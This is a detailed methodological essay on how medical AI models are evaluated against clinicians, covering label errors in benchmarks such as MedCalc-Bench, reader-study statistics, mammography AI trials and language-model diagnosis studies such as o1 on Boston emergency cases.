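Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, recalculated the answers to the 1,047 test questions. They gave each question to five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web and run code but could not see the original label. They accepted an answer if at least four copies agreed, or if three agreed and another came very close. This produced 887 new labels, of which 220 differed from the original by more than 5% and another 66 marked the score as impossible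 to calculate from the case. Together these are 27% of the test. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, a script had counted part of a coma score twice.

Three physicians on the team then answered 50 of the disputed questions, mostly without seeing either label. They agreed with the new label in 37 cases (74%) and with the original in ten (20%). These 50 cases came from a list that ranked the largest disagreements first, so well over 20% of all the original labels are correct. If physicians rejected the original label in 80% of all 286 disputes, 229 labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test. That is slightly below the team's estimate of at least 27%, but the estimate leaves out the 160 questions on which the copies of Gemini could not agree. Only one physician answered each question, so some of the physicians' answers may be wrong too.

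Four leading language models agreed with 62.5% to 69.4% of the original labels on the 887 questions. The same outputs scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new labels. Up to about seven points of the increase could come from the 66 unanswerable questions, where the original labels marked a model wrong for rightly declining to answer. Some of the rest may come from shared mistakes, because a language model wrote nearly all of the new labels and other language models may misread a case in the same way. The physicians checked too few labels to show how much of the increase is real.

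No clinicians took the test, but the physicians' 50 answers would have scored only 20% against the original labels. Comparing physicians with models on those labels would have understated the physicians' accuracy too, and it would have favoured whichever side made the same mistakes as GPT-4. Models can learn such mistakes in training. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on the original labels and another on the new labels. The first matched the physicians on 38% of the 50 questions, and the second on 52%.

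Faulty labels only partly explain the low scores on this test. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) fixed more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. Giving GLM-4.6V and GLM-4.7 the calculator's specification then raised their accuracy from about 52% to between 81% and 85%. GPT-5.2-Thinking reached 95% to 97%, and Krohn-Grimberghe attributes most of its remaining errors to faulty labels and ambiguous questions.

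### A national eye-screening programme

Graders check photographs of the back of the eye for retinal damage caused by diabetes. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (2024), Wang, Han and colleagues ran an existing model on 736,083 such photographs from a Chinese screening programme. One trained grader had read every photograph. Another had reread all the positive ones and 15% of the negative ones, and a more senior grader had settled disagreements.

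The model disagreed with these labels on 67,225 photographs. Ophthalmologists re-examined a random sample of them without seeing the label or the model's answer. They judged that 560 of 880 positive labels (64%) and 140 of 2,710 negative labels (5%) were wrong. The graders' most common errors were mistaking severe short-sightedness for diabetic damage and overlooking laser scars.

Applying these rates to all the disagreements gives about 8,900 wrong labels, or 1.2% of the total. Correcting them raised the model's measured sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. The effect was large because only 45,740 photographs had positive labels, and about 5,900 of those labels were wrong. The same counts also give the graders' accuracy.

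| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model, original labels | 79.6% | 91.6% |
| Model, corrected labels | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Graders, corrected labels | 93.0% | 99.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the model's corrected figures as 92.5% and 98.5%, but those are its earlier laboratory scores. The correction removed most of the model's apparent weakness in finding disease, but the graders were about as sensitive as the model and had far fewer false positives.

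This correction covered only the disagreements, which favours the model. Wang and colleagues also checked a few of the photographs on which the model and the graders agreed, and found wrong labels in 2.5% of 200 agreed positives and 0.1% of 1,000 agreed negatives. They judged that rates this low would hardly change the result. But the model and the graders agreed on 632,457 negatives, so even 0.1% means about 630 more missed cases. Including both rates lowers the model's corrected sensitivity to about 90.5%. The 0.1% comes from a single photograph, and the true rate could plausibly be more than five times higher, which would put sensitivity at about 85%. The label errors therefore lowered the model's measured sensitivity by between five and 12 points.

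### Chest radiographs

The best available reference standard for a chest radiograph is often the opinion of radiologists. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, measured how much such labels depend on which radiologists give them and how they settle disagreements. They divided nine US-certified radiologists into two groups, and three from each group read each of 1,100 radiographs. They then compared the groups' labels using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

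| Finding | One reader from each group | Majority of three | Positive if any reader says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

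A majority vote was more reproducible than a single reader for every finding. Discussion improved agreement further for fractures, because readers mostly disagreed when someone had overlooked one, and they usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. For nodules, discussion made agreement slightly worse. In one group, discussion increased the number of positive labels for every finding except fluid in the lungs, by between 8% and 66% depending on the finding. Duggan and colleagues measured only how well the panels agreed. They did not test whether the labels were right or score a model, but a model's sensitivity and specificity would clearly change with the labeling method.

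Large public collections of chest radiographs mostly use cheaper labels, which a program extracts from the original reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, had two radiologists check 120 images from each of two collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. One radiologist agreed with 52% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and the other with 59%. For CheXpert, the figures were 49% and 50% overall, and only 35% and 15% for the pneumonia labels.

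The program seems to be responsible for many of these disagreements. It can mistake a phrase such as "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" for a finding of pneumonia. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the labels of 70 images, and the original report supported the radiologist's view in 64 of them. But the two radiologists differed on about 20% of the images, so some of the disagreement comes from images that are hard to read.

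The sample contained 20 images for each of six labels, which overrepresented the rarer, less reliable labels, so these percentages do not describe the whole collections. Weighting the results to match the larger sets Rafferty and Rajan used to train their models raises agreement to 69% and 73% for MIMIC-CXR, and to 55% and 57% for CheXpert. The radiologists also saw each label before judging it, which may have made them more likely to accept it. The check did not rescore any model, but a model trained on the program's labels could outscore radiologists on such a collection by repeating the program's mistakes.

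### Stroke records

Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, tested 22 language models on 2,416 reports of procedures to remove clots from the brains of stroke patients. The models extracted eight facts from each report. The labels were the records that hospital staff without formal clinical training had already made of these facts. The best model, Meta's LLaMA3.3-70B, reached 94.8% accuracy against these labels.

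For each fact, the researchers took 20 random cases on which this model and the staff disagreed. Two senior stroke physicians and four medical students read the reports and decided which answers were correct. The model was right in all 20 cases about whether the patient had received a clot-dissolving drug. It was right in only one of the 20 cases about whether surgeons had widened an artery inside the skull with a balloon, probably because the reports describe this procedure in many ways. Zhong and colleagues count seven of the eight facts in the model's favour, although the model and the staff were each right in half the cases about stents inside the skull.

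A score of 100% against 0% in the disputed cases overstates the gap across all the reports. The gap is zero where the two agreed, so the overall gap is the gap in the disputed cases multiplied by the fraction of reports on which they disagreed.

| Fact | Disagreed on | Model right | Staff right | Model's lead across all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug given | 4.5% | 100% | 0% | 4.5 points |
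| Severity of the stroke | 12.7% | 95% | 5% | 11.4 points |
| Blood flow after the procedure | 8.5% | 90% | 5% | 7.2 points |
| Stent in the neck artery | 0.9% | 80% | 20% | 0.5 points |

Rechecking only disagreements is a fair way to measure this gap, because the labels are the staff's own answers, but it does not show how accurate either side is overall.

Even these smaller leads may be too large. The staff had also used structured tables with details that the reports sometimes lacked, whereas the physicians and students saw only the reports. Staff who copied a correct value from a table could therefore be marked wrong. There were also only 20 cases per fact, so a score of 80% is consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

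The panel had six members, but whenever the two physicians agreed, they outvoted the four students, because each physician's vote counted 0.7 and the students' votes together counted 0.8. This weighting nearly guaranteed the physicians' accuracy of at least 95% against the panel's verdict.

### Which way better labels move the score

Relabelling raised the models' scores on MedCalc-Bench and in the eye-screening programme, but in the knee study it shrank the benefit of the classifier's advice so much that it was no longer clear there was one. The relabelling methods may explain part of this difference. In the eye-screening study, the correction used only cases where the model had disagreed with the original labels, and for MedCalc-Bench a language model wrote nearly all the new labels. Both methods tend to favour the model. The knee panel, by contrast, graded every image without seeing the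 classifier's answers.

That is one small study whose own labels are questionable, so it cannot establish a general rule. Better labels can also raise a model's score without showing that it is more accurate than clinicians. In the eye-screening programme, the model's sensitivity rose by up to 12 points, but the graders were still right on about 99% of the photographs, compared with 92% for the model.

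## Imaging models compared with radiologists

Most comparisons between a model and radiologists use one of two designs. In a reader study, radiologists judge a fixed set of old images for research, and their decisions do not affect patients. In a recorded-decision study, researchers run the model on old scans and compare its output with the original radiologist's decision, much as Wang and colleagues did with the graders in the Chinese eye-screening programme.

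In a reader study, the radiologists and the model assess the same cases, but the radiologists aren't working under their normal conditions. A recorded-decision study uses the decisions radiologists made in normal practice, but those decisions also affected which diseases were found. Many of the examples come from breast imaging, because screening programmes record both the decisions and the later diagnoses.

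### Readers and cases as samples

Radiologists differ a lot in accuracy. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms?* (2008) summarises a study of 123 US radiologists who interpreted 35,895 mammograms of women with signs or symptoms of breast cancer between 1996 and 2003. Their sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, with a median of 79%, and their false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 16%. Each radiologist read only about 290 mammograms on average, so chance must account for part of this range. But sensitivity varied substantially even among radiologists with similar false-positive rates, so different thresholds do not explain all of the variation.

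A claim about radiologists in general has to allow for chance in which radiologists took part and which cases they read. Studies usually do this with a multi-reader multi-case design. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* explains that the readers should be typical of those who would read the images in practice, and should not know who has the disease or how common it is in the set. In a fully crossed design, every reader judges every case. In a split-plot design, groups of readers judge different blocks of cases. With twelve readers and 300 cases, a fully crossed design takes 3,600 readings, but a split-plot design with three groups of four readers, each group reading its own 100 cases, takes only 1,200. When the same people read the cases twice, for example with and without a model's help, researchers often leave at least a month between sessions so that the readers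 forget the images.

The number of readers matters when a model is compared with a panel of radiologists. Suppose the model's AUC is 0.04 above the panel's average. Suppose also that the choice of cases gives this difference a standard error of 0.015, and that the AUCs of individual radiologists have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Readers | Sources of chance included | 95% confidence interval for the lead | *p*-value |
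|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cases only | 0.011 to 0.069 | 0.008 |
| 5 | Cases and readers | −0.013 to 0.093 | 0.14 |
| 20 | Cases and readers | 0.003 to 0.077 | 0.03 |

The first row supports only the claim that the model beat these five readers. More cases would not be enough to support a broader claim, because even with unlimited cases, having only five readers would leave an uncertainty of about 0.044 either way. This calculation is simplified, and a full analysis also accounts for some readers finding particular cases harder than others do, which widens the interval further when there are few readers. Standard software is now available for the full analysis. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) uses the Obuchowski–Rockette method, which treats both readers and cases as random samples.

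### The average of several readers

Researchers often summarise a panel of radiologists by separately averaging its members' sensitivities and specificities. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, argue that this underestimates the radiologists' performance but not the model's.

Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled, but one is strict about calling an image positive and the other is lenient. For each radiologist, impressions of how suspicious an image looks follow a bell curve for healthy patients and another of the same width, centred two standard deviations higher, for diseased patients. Both radiologists are therefore on the same ROC curve, with an AUC of 0.92.

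| | False positives | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reader | 5% | 64% |
| Lenient reader | 35% | 95% |
| Average of the two | 20% | 79% |
| Their shared curve at 20% false positives | 20% | 88% |

A model with exactly the same skill, set to 20% false positives, would seem eight points more sensitive than the "average radiologist". This is because the ROC curve bulges towards the top left, so the average of two points on it falls below the curve. The error grows with the distance between the readers' thresholds. If the two radiologists had worked at 10% and 15% false positives, it would have been less than half a point.

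Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend a method from meta-analysis, where statisticians have long had to combine studies that used different thresholds. It fits a summary ROC curve to the readers' individual two-by-two tables, accounting for the correlation between sensitivity and specificity. They applied it to several well-known studies.

| Study | Readers | Model's AUC | Readers' summary AUC (95% confidence interval) |
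|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, photographs | 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
| Any abnormality, knee MRI | Radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons | 0.937 | 0.953 (0.937–0.969) |
| Pneumonia, chest radiographs | 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66–0.83) |

In the skin cancer study, the dermatologists' average point lay below the model's curve, yet only four of the 22 dermatologists did worse than that average. The pneumonia study had the other problem, too few readers. It reported that its model, CheXNet, was significantly better than the average radiologist, but with four readers and about 60 cases of pneumonia, the confidence interval for the radiologists' AUC easily includes the model's AUC.

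These re-analyses also have weaknesses. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the individual results off published graphs by eye. A summary AUC also includes thresholds at which none of the doctors worked, where the curve depends on the formula the statistician chose. I would not conclude that the dermatologists were better than the model because their AUC was 0.97 and the model's was 0.94.

The average still fairly describes what a department achieves. If the strict and the lenient reader each see half of a hospital's patients, the hospital finds 79% of its cancers at a 20% false-positive rate, and an equally skilled model with one fixed threshold would find 88% at the same rate. The model's advantage would then come from consistency rather than skill, and the hospital could get the same gain by having its radiologists agree on a threshold. Averaging is therefore a poor way to compare skill,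 which is what most of these studies set out to do.

Scoring radiologists on coarse answers can put them at a similar disadvantage. Models usually return a score on a fine scale, but radiologists often answer yes or no, or choose from a few grades. If researchers join a reader's few points with straight lines, the area under those lines is smaller than the area under the true curve. A reader on the curve above who gave only yes-or-no answers, at 20% false positives, would get an area of 0.84 instead of 0.92. Asking for a score out of 100 solves this, but Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that radiologists never give such scores in practice. The 2026 ultrasound study collected both a score and a decision on whether to recall the patient, and analysed them separately.

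### Reading outside the clinic

Radiologists who read images for research usually lack some of the information they have at work, which may include the patient's history and earlier images. Earlier images can show that a suspicious patch has been unchanged for years. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies have found that earlier mammograms reduce false positives but don't affect the number of cancers found. Many models cannot use earlier images, so withholding them from both the model and the radiologists puts only the radiologists at a disadvantage. Research readings also differ from clinical ones because a missed cancer or a needless biopsy recommendation doesn't harm a patient.

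In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) compared radiologists' performance in the clinic and in a laboratory study. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average they had done better in the clinic (*p* = 0.035) and had differed less from one another there (*p* < 0.01). If that holds generally, reader studies understate radiologists' accuracy, and the wider spread among readers can understate it further by increasing the averaging error.

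In *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013), ten expert readers in Australia each reread about 200 mammograms that they had reported in the past five years. Agreement between their new and old readings was 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, almost as high as the 0.77 for a separate group that read one set twice. Agreement was lowest when the readers had no earlier images. Measured performance was, if anything, higher in the test than in the clinic. Soh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found the reverse because their radiologists had extra images or computer-aided detection only in the clinic.

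Soh and colleagues' choice of cases may also have contributed. They designed each set to include ten cancers that the reader had found and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed the reader's clinical sensitivity at about 50%. Some of those misses were probably lapses, and a reader who looks again will catch a few. The direction of the laboratory effect is therefore uncertain, and a lead of a few points in a reader study could easily shrink or grow in a clinic.

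Radiologists also read differently when cancer is unusually common in the test set. Fewer than 1 in 100 screening mammograms shows cancer, but in a test set the figure may be 25 in 100. Radiologists who know or guess this recall more people. This moves them along their ROC curve towards higher sensitivity and more false alarms, while the model's threshold stays the same.

### The 1,258 readers

Some of these problems appear in the comparison with the largest number of specialist readers, *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used PERFORMS, a quality-assurance scheme in which people who read mammograms for the UK's National Health Service (NHS) regularly judge sets of 60 difficult cases. They ran a commercial model from Lunit on ten of these sets and compared it with 1,258 readers, of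 whom 55% were radiologists and 40% were specially trained radiographers. The abstract's "1,200 mammograms" are the two breasts of each of 600 women. Cancer was present in 318 of the breasts (27%).

| | Model | Average reader |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.942 | 0.878 |
| Sensitivity, at the developer's threshold | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Specificity, at the developer's threshold | 87.4% | 79.2% |
| Sensitivity, at the readers' specificity | 92.1% | 87.5% |

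With so many readers, the choice of readers adds almost no uncertainty. The result clearly applies to British mammogram readers taking this test, but it is less certain how far it applies to their ordinary work. The readers recalled 21% of the cancer-free breasts, far more than screening clinics normally recall, partly because experienced radiologists had selected challenging cases and perhaps partly because the readers expected cancers. Selecting challenging cases can also enlarge a model's lead, and neither the model nor the readers had earlier images.

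The average reader's sensitivity and specificity are means across readers, and the readers' AUC is based on a five-point scale, whereas the model scored cases from 0 to 100. At matched specificity, the model's sensitivity was 4.6 percentage points higher (*p* = 0.051), a difference smaller than the averaging error in the example of the strict and the lenient reader. If the readers' thresholds varied widely, averaging could explain much of this difference, but it seems unlikely to explain all of the difference in specificity.

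Taib and colleagues also checked whether the model had found the right spot. In one breast, it gave a score of 47, well above the recall threshold of 10, to an area away from the cancer, while 36.7% of the readers located the cancer correctly. Scoring by breast counts that as a success for the model. When the researchers required the right location, the model's AUC fell to 0.929, but the readers' fell further, to 0.851, so credit for flagging the wrong spot does not explain the model's lead. Lunit paid for the research but, according to the paper, had no part in producing it.

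### Comparing a model with decisions made in care

A recorded-decision study uses decisions that radiologists made in practice instead of readings made in a laboratory. The radiologists had the history and earlier images and were deciding about real patients, and the records may cover tens of thousands of people. However, these studies are prone to verification bias, because a screening programme finds most cancers through a radiologist's decision to recall the patient.

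Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have a visible cancer, and a radiologist and a model would each flag 60 of the 80, with unrelated mistakes. The radiologist's recalls lead to 60 diagnoses, and the model flags 45 of those. If the researchers count only these 60 cancers, the radiologist has a sensitivity of 100% and the model 75%. If ten of the 20 women the radiologist missed develop symptoms over the next two years, counting them reduces the radiologist's sensitivity to 60 out of 70, or 86%, while the model's stays at about 75%. The two sensitivities are equal only if all 20 missed cancers are diagnosed.

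Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, ran a commercial model, Transpara, on the mammograms of women attending an Australian screening service for the first time in 2017. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, and a third had settled any disagreements. The radiologists had recalled 728 women. The researchers counted the 798 women who got Transpara's highest score as recalled by the model.

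| Cancers counted | Radiologists | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive and early (in situ) cancers found at the 2017 screen | 67 of 67 (100%) | 63 of 67 (94%) |
| Invasive cancers found in 2017, plus later ones with signs visible in 2017 | 54 of 67 (81%) | 59 of 67 (88%) |

Both rows total 67 cancers, but they are different groups. Adding the later cancers reversed the order, though the difference in the second row could well be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). The model alone had flagged eight of the cancers and the radiologists alone had found three.

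Follow-up also creates a smaller bias in the other direction, in favour of the model. Some cancers that appear two years later were not yet visible to any reader at the time of the screen. Each one counts as a miss for the radiologists, who had cleared these women, but a model that flags many healthy women will flag some of them by luck. To deal with this, Waugh and colleagues had three experienced radiologists review the 2017 images, at first without seeing the model's scores, and excluded 15 later cancers that had shown no signs. The model had flagged one of the 15 (7%), which is about what luck would produce, since it had flagged 8% of all the women the radiologists cleared.

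Even good follow-up misses some slow-growing cancers, so the model's correct flags on those cancers are counted as false alarms. The assessment clinic might also have examined the flagged woman in 2017 and found nothing, so a flag is not equivalent to a diagnosis.

### A model that matched the expert and lost to the clinic

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning based on ultrasound images assists breast lesion diagnosis in China*, used both designs on the same patients. Their comparison set had 201 women with a breast lesion, 88 of whom had cancer confirmed by pathology. Five radiologists judged saved ultrasound images. The researchers also had the assessment a radiologist recorded during each woman's original examination.

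| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.924 | 90% | 82% | 86% |
| Original assessment in the clinic | 0.969 | 99% | 53% | 73% |
| Expert, saved images | 0.935 | 95% | 74% | 84% |
| Experienced radiologist, saved images | 0.901 | 98% | 52% | 72% |
| Three less experienced radiologists, saved images | 0.778–0.852 | 93–100% | 18–47% | 53–67% |

By AUC, the model was about level with an expert of more than 18 years' experience, but significantly worse than the clinic radiologists' original assessment (*p* = 0.006). Those radiologists needed only three years' experience to take part, but they had the patient in front of them and could move the probe, look at blood flow and tissue stiffness, and check the lymph nodes. The expert had only a few still images. The reader study alone would have shown that the model roughly matched an expert, but not that it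 did worse than ordinary care.

Accuracy reverses the ranking, with the model 12 points ahead of the clinic. The clinic's radiologists had counted any lesion with a low or higher suspicion of cancer as positive. They missed one cancer and raised 53 false alarms, while the model missed nine and raised 20. Few patients would accept eight more missed cancers to avoid 33 biopsies. The clinic's higher AUC suggests that, with a stricter cutoff, its radiologists could have raised fewer false alarms while missing only a few more cancers. The study included only women with a pathology result, so neither the clinic's figures nor the model's apply to women whom doctors had confidently reassured.

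### Google's mammography model

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study to use both designs. It evaluated a Google model that estimated cancer risk from a set of mammograms. The recorded-decision comparison used data on 25,856 women from the UK, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, and an enriched set of 3,097 women from the US, with 686 cancers within 27 months.

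| | UK, first reader | US, radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in false positives | 1.2 points | 5.7 points |
| Reduction in missed cancers | 2.7 points | 9.4 points |

In the UK set, 2.7 points amounts to about 11 cancers, and 1.2 points to about 300 women spared an unnecessary recall. These figures compare the model with the first reader, but in British screening a second person also reads each mammogram and the programme settles disagreements. The model was non-inferior, within a margin of five points, to the second reader, who could see the first reader's opinion, and to the final joint decision. The study therefore showed that the model was superior to one radiologist, but not to the screening process. A later review in the *BMJ* found no system more accurate than two radiologists working together.

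In the reader study, six US radiologists judged 500 of the American cases. The model's AUC was 0.740, higher than that of any of the six, whose average was 0.625. The radiologists had each woman's age, history and earlier mammograms where available, whereas the model had only the latest images. The gap is large, and McKinney and colleagues allowed for the choice of both readers and cases when they tested it. But 0.625 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and it is far below the British readers' 0.878 in PERFORMS. The American set included cancers diagnosed up to 27 months after the mammogram, some of which probably left no visible trace at the time. A gap of 0.115 on such a set is weak evidence of how large the gap would be among ordinary patients.

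Oakden-Rayner and Palmer re-analysed the original radiologists' decisions. They found that the average of the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity fell below the whole confidence band of the summary curve, and that only a few radiologists, who had read a small share of the cases, did worse than the average. They argued that the paper therefore understated the typical radiologist's performance. They did not test whether the model would still outperform the radiologists under their analysis, and the average still correctly describes what the screening service achieved.

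In another reply, published in *Nature* in October 2020, Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected that other researchers could not check the study without the computer code and fuller details of the method. McKinney and colleagues published a response, but *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) still described the study as having been "deemed to be unreproducible". It responded to the problem with a public collection of five open-source models that anyone can run on their own mammograms in the same way. For years, then, readers had to trust the team that built the model for the 2020 figures, though the objection does not show that those figures were wrong.

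In 2026 a group from Google, Imperial College London and several NHS centres reported on a newer version of the model, using 115,973 mammograms from five screening services, again with 39 months of follow-up (Imperial College London, *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*). The model flagged 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first reader. Its sensitivity was higher (54.1% against 43.7%) and its specificity slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). On these figures, the model would have flagged about 210 more cancers than the first reader and raised about 1,000 more false alarms, or roughly five for each extra cancer. In 2020 the model had the advantage in both sensitivity and specificity.

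The same group also ran a reader study of the whole screening process, comparing the original double reading and arbitration with a version in which the model replaced the second reader (Google Research, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*). *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that the model performed about as well as the human second reader, but that some of the doctors distrusted its output. That distrust matters for the 210 extra cancers because a flag leads to a diagnosis only if the arbitrators act on it, and the recorded decisions cannot show how often they would have.

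## Language models compared with physicians on past cases

An imaging model answers a fixed question about a scan, whereas a general-purpose language model reads free text and can name any disease. Researchers testing a language model must therefore also decide what the model and the doctors may read, and how to judge whether an answer of "bacterial endocarditis" matches a label of "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*".

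These choices differed across the studies behind three prominent claims of 2026. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in April, tested OpenAI's o1 models, partly on the Boston emergency patients that Michigan Public described. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO, and *Science* published a newer version of that work in October 2026. The third system, MIRA, built by researchers in Dresden and Heidelberg, is an agent, meaning a language model that can act through software tools. *Nature* published their results in June 2026.

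| | o1, emergency experiment | MAI-DxO, 2025 version | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 76 patients admitted to one Boston hospital | 304 published puzzles, of which physicians tried 56 | More than 500 emergency records from the same Boston hospital |
| Source of the label | Two internists who read the whole record | The diagnosis printed in the journal | The diagnosis in the hospital's records |
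| Scoring | The same two internists, blinded to the source | A language model with a rubric | Agreement with the recorded diagnosis |
| Comparators | Two other internists | 21 generalists without reference works | Four board-certified physicians, and a mixed group that included two residents |

### Second opinions on 76 emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) described the emergency experiment most fully in their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They randomly selected 80 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center over two weeks and were admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. They could not retrieve one record, so the preprint covers 79 cases, and the journal version covers 76. For each patient, they collected what staff had written at triage by a nurse, at assessment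 by an emergency physician, and at admission.

Two internists among the authors set the labels. Each read a patient's entire record, including later visits, and wrote down a final diagnosis. They then settled their differences in person. Two other internists read the text from each of the three points and listed possible diagnoses. o1 and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, did the same.

To hide the source of each list, a program reduced it to at most five disease names, and a language model spelled out the abbreviations. An emergency physician compared 100 of the reduced lists with the originals and found that one had changed in meaning. The two internists who had set the labels then scored every list from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 means the list contains the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

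| Lists scoring 4 or 5, of 76 | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages. At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the first physician and 13 more than the second. A lead of nine is not large in a sample of 76. The researchers used a regression model, but on McNemar's test that lead would be significant only if there were 21 or fewer cases that either o1 or the first physician got right and the other got wrong. The two physicians also differed by five to nine percentage points, while o1 led the better of them by three to 12, so a third internist could easily have come close to o1 or beaten it.

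This is in several ways the best-designed of the three comparisons. The researchers selected the patients at random, the label is based on information that nobody had at triage, and the graders scored human and machine lists mixed together. The records are also private, so they were very unlikely to be in o1's training data.

However, the sample includes only patients whom doctors later admitted, and nobody at triage knows who those will be. Leaving out everyone who went home removes most of the patients with minor illnesses, so the study can't show how often o1 would suggest a serious diagnosis for them.

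The text also contained the treating staff's opinions. The triage data included a "presumptive diagnosis", and the admission notes included the admitting doctors' assessment and plan. A good score at the last stage therefore partly reflects reading those doctors' conclusions, and the internists who set the label had read the same notes. The physicians compared with o1 had the same advantage, which may be one reason why o1's lead over the first physician shrank to two patients.

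The scoring favors long lists because a wrong suggestion doesn't lower the score. A doctor who lists two likely diagnoses has fewer chances to include the correct one than a model that lists five. The comparison is fair only if the physicians filled their lists as readily as o1 did, and doctors usually don't write down diagnoses they think are unlikely.

The graders gave the same score to 496 of 911 lists (54%), with a kappa of 0.51, and settled the rest by discussion. Only some of these disagreements affect the results in the table. A disagreement between 0 and 2 doesn't, but one between 3 and 4 does, and it depends on what counts as "very close".

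Brodeur and colleagues also asked the graders to guess whether each list came from a person or a machine. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, this grader guessed on about one list in six and was right more than nine times out of ten. The other grader guessed on about one in 18 and did little better than chance. The blinding evidently worked for most lists, but one grader could probably recognize the source of some.

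One objection is that the study compared the model with internists rather than emergency physicians, and did not score the doctors who had treated these patients. Brodeur and colleagues accept part of this. They call the experiment a proof of concept and point out that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, rather than name the disease. They also note that the study covered only text, while doctors also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient seems.

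### Physicians' scores from earlier studies

The abstract refers to "hundreds of physicians", but only two took part in the emergency experiment. The other five experiments used o1-preview, an earlier release, and took the physicians' scores from previous studies.

| Experiment | Cases | o1-preview | Physicians in the earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-ups of clinical reasoning with a perfect score | 20, in four stages each | 78 of 80 | Attending physicians 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
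| Treatment decisions, median score | 5 | 89% | 34% (41% if they could use GPT-4) |
| Diagnostic vignettes, median score | 6 | 97% | 74% (76% if they could use GPT-4) |

Reusing old scores saves a lot of work, but it means that the model and the physicians are graded separately. In these three experiments, two physicians graded the model's new answers, and the researchers compared the results with the scores that physicians' answers had received in the earlier study. If the new graders were more generous than the earlier ones, that would account for part of the model's lead. The new graders also saw only the model's answers, so they could not be blinded to the source. The researchers could have measured any difference in grading by having the new graders score some of the old answers, mixed in with the new ones. More generous grading is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap on treatment decisions,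 but it could explain much of a smaller gap.

The number of cases limits these experiments more than the number of doctors. On the six diagnostic vignettes, the model scored 20.2 points higher than physicians with conventional resources (confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9, *p* = 0.055). On the reasoning cases, it did not include significantly more "cannot-miss" diagnoses (dangerous ones that a doctor must consider at triage) than the attending physicians or residents did. So the abstract's statement that the model outperformed the physician baselines in all experiments is too strong.

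Most of the "hundreds" of clinicians come from an experiment on estimating probabilities. In the earlier study, 553 practitioners, 61 of them nurse practitioners or physician assistants, estimated the chance of disease before and after a test in five primary care cases. The model's estimates were modestly better than GPT-4's overall, and the clinicians' estimates varied far more than either model's. The large panel makes the clinicians' average very precise for those five cases, but it doesn't show how the clinicians or the model would do on other cases.

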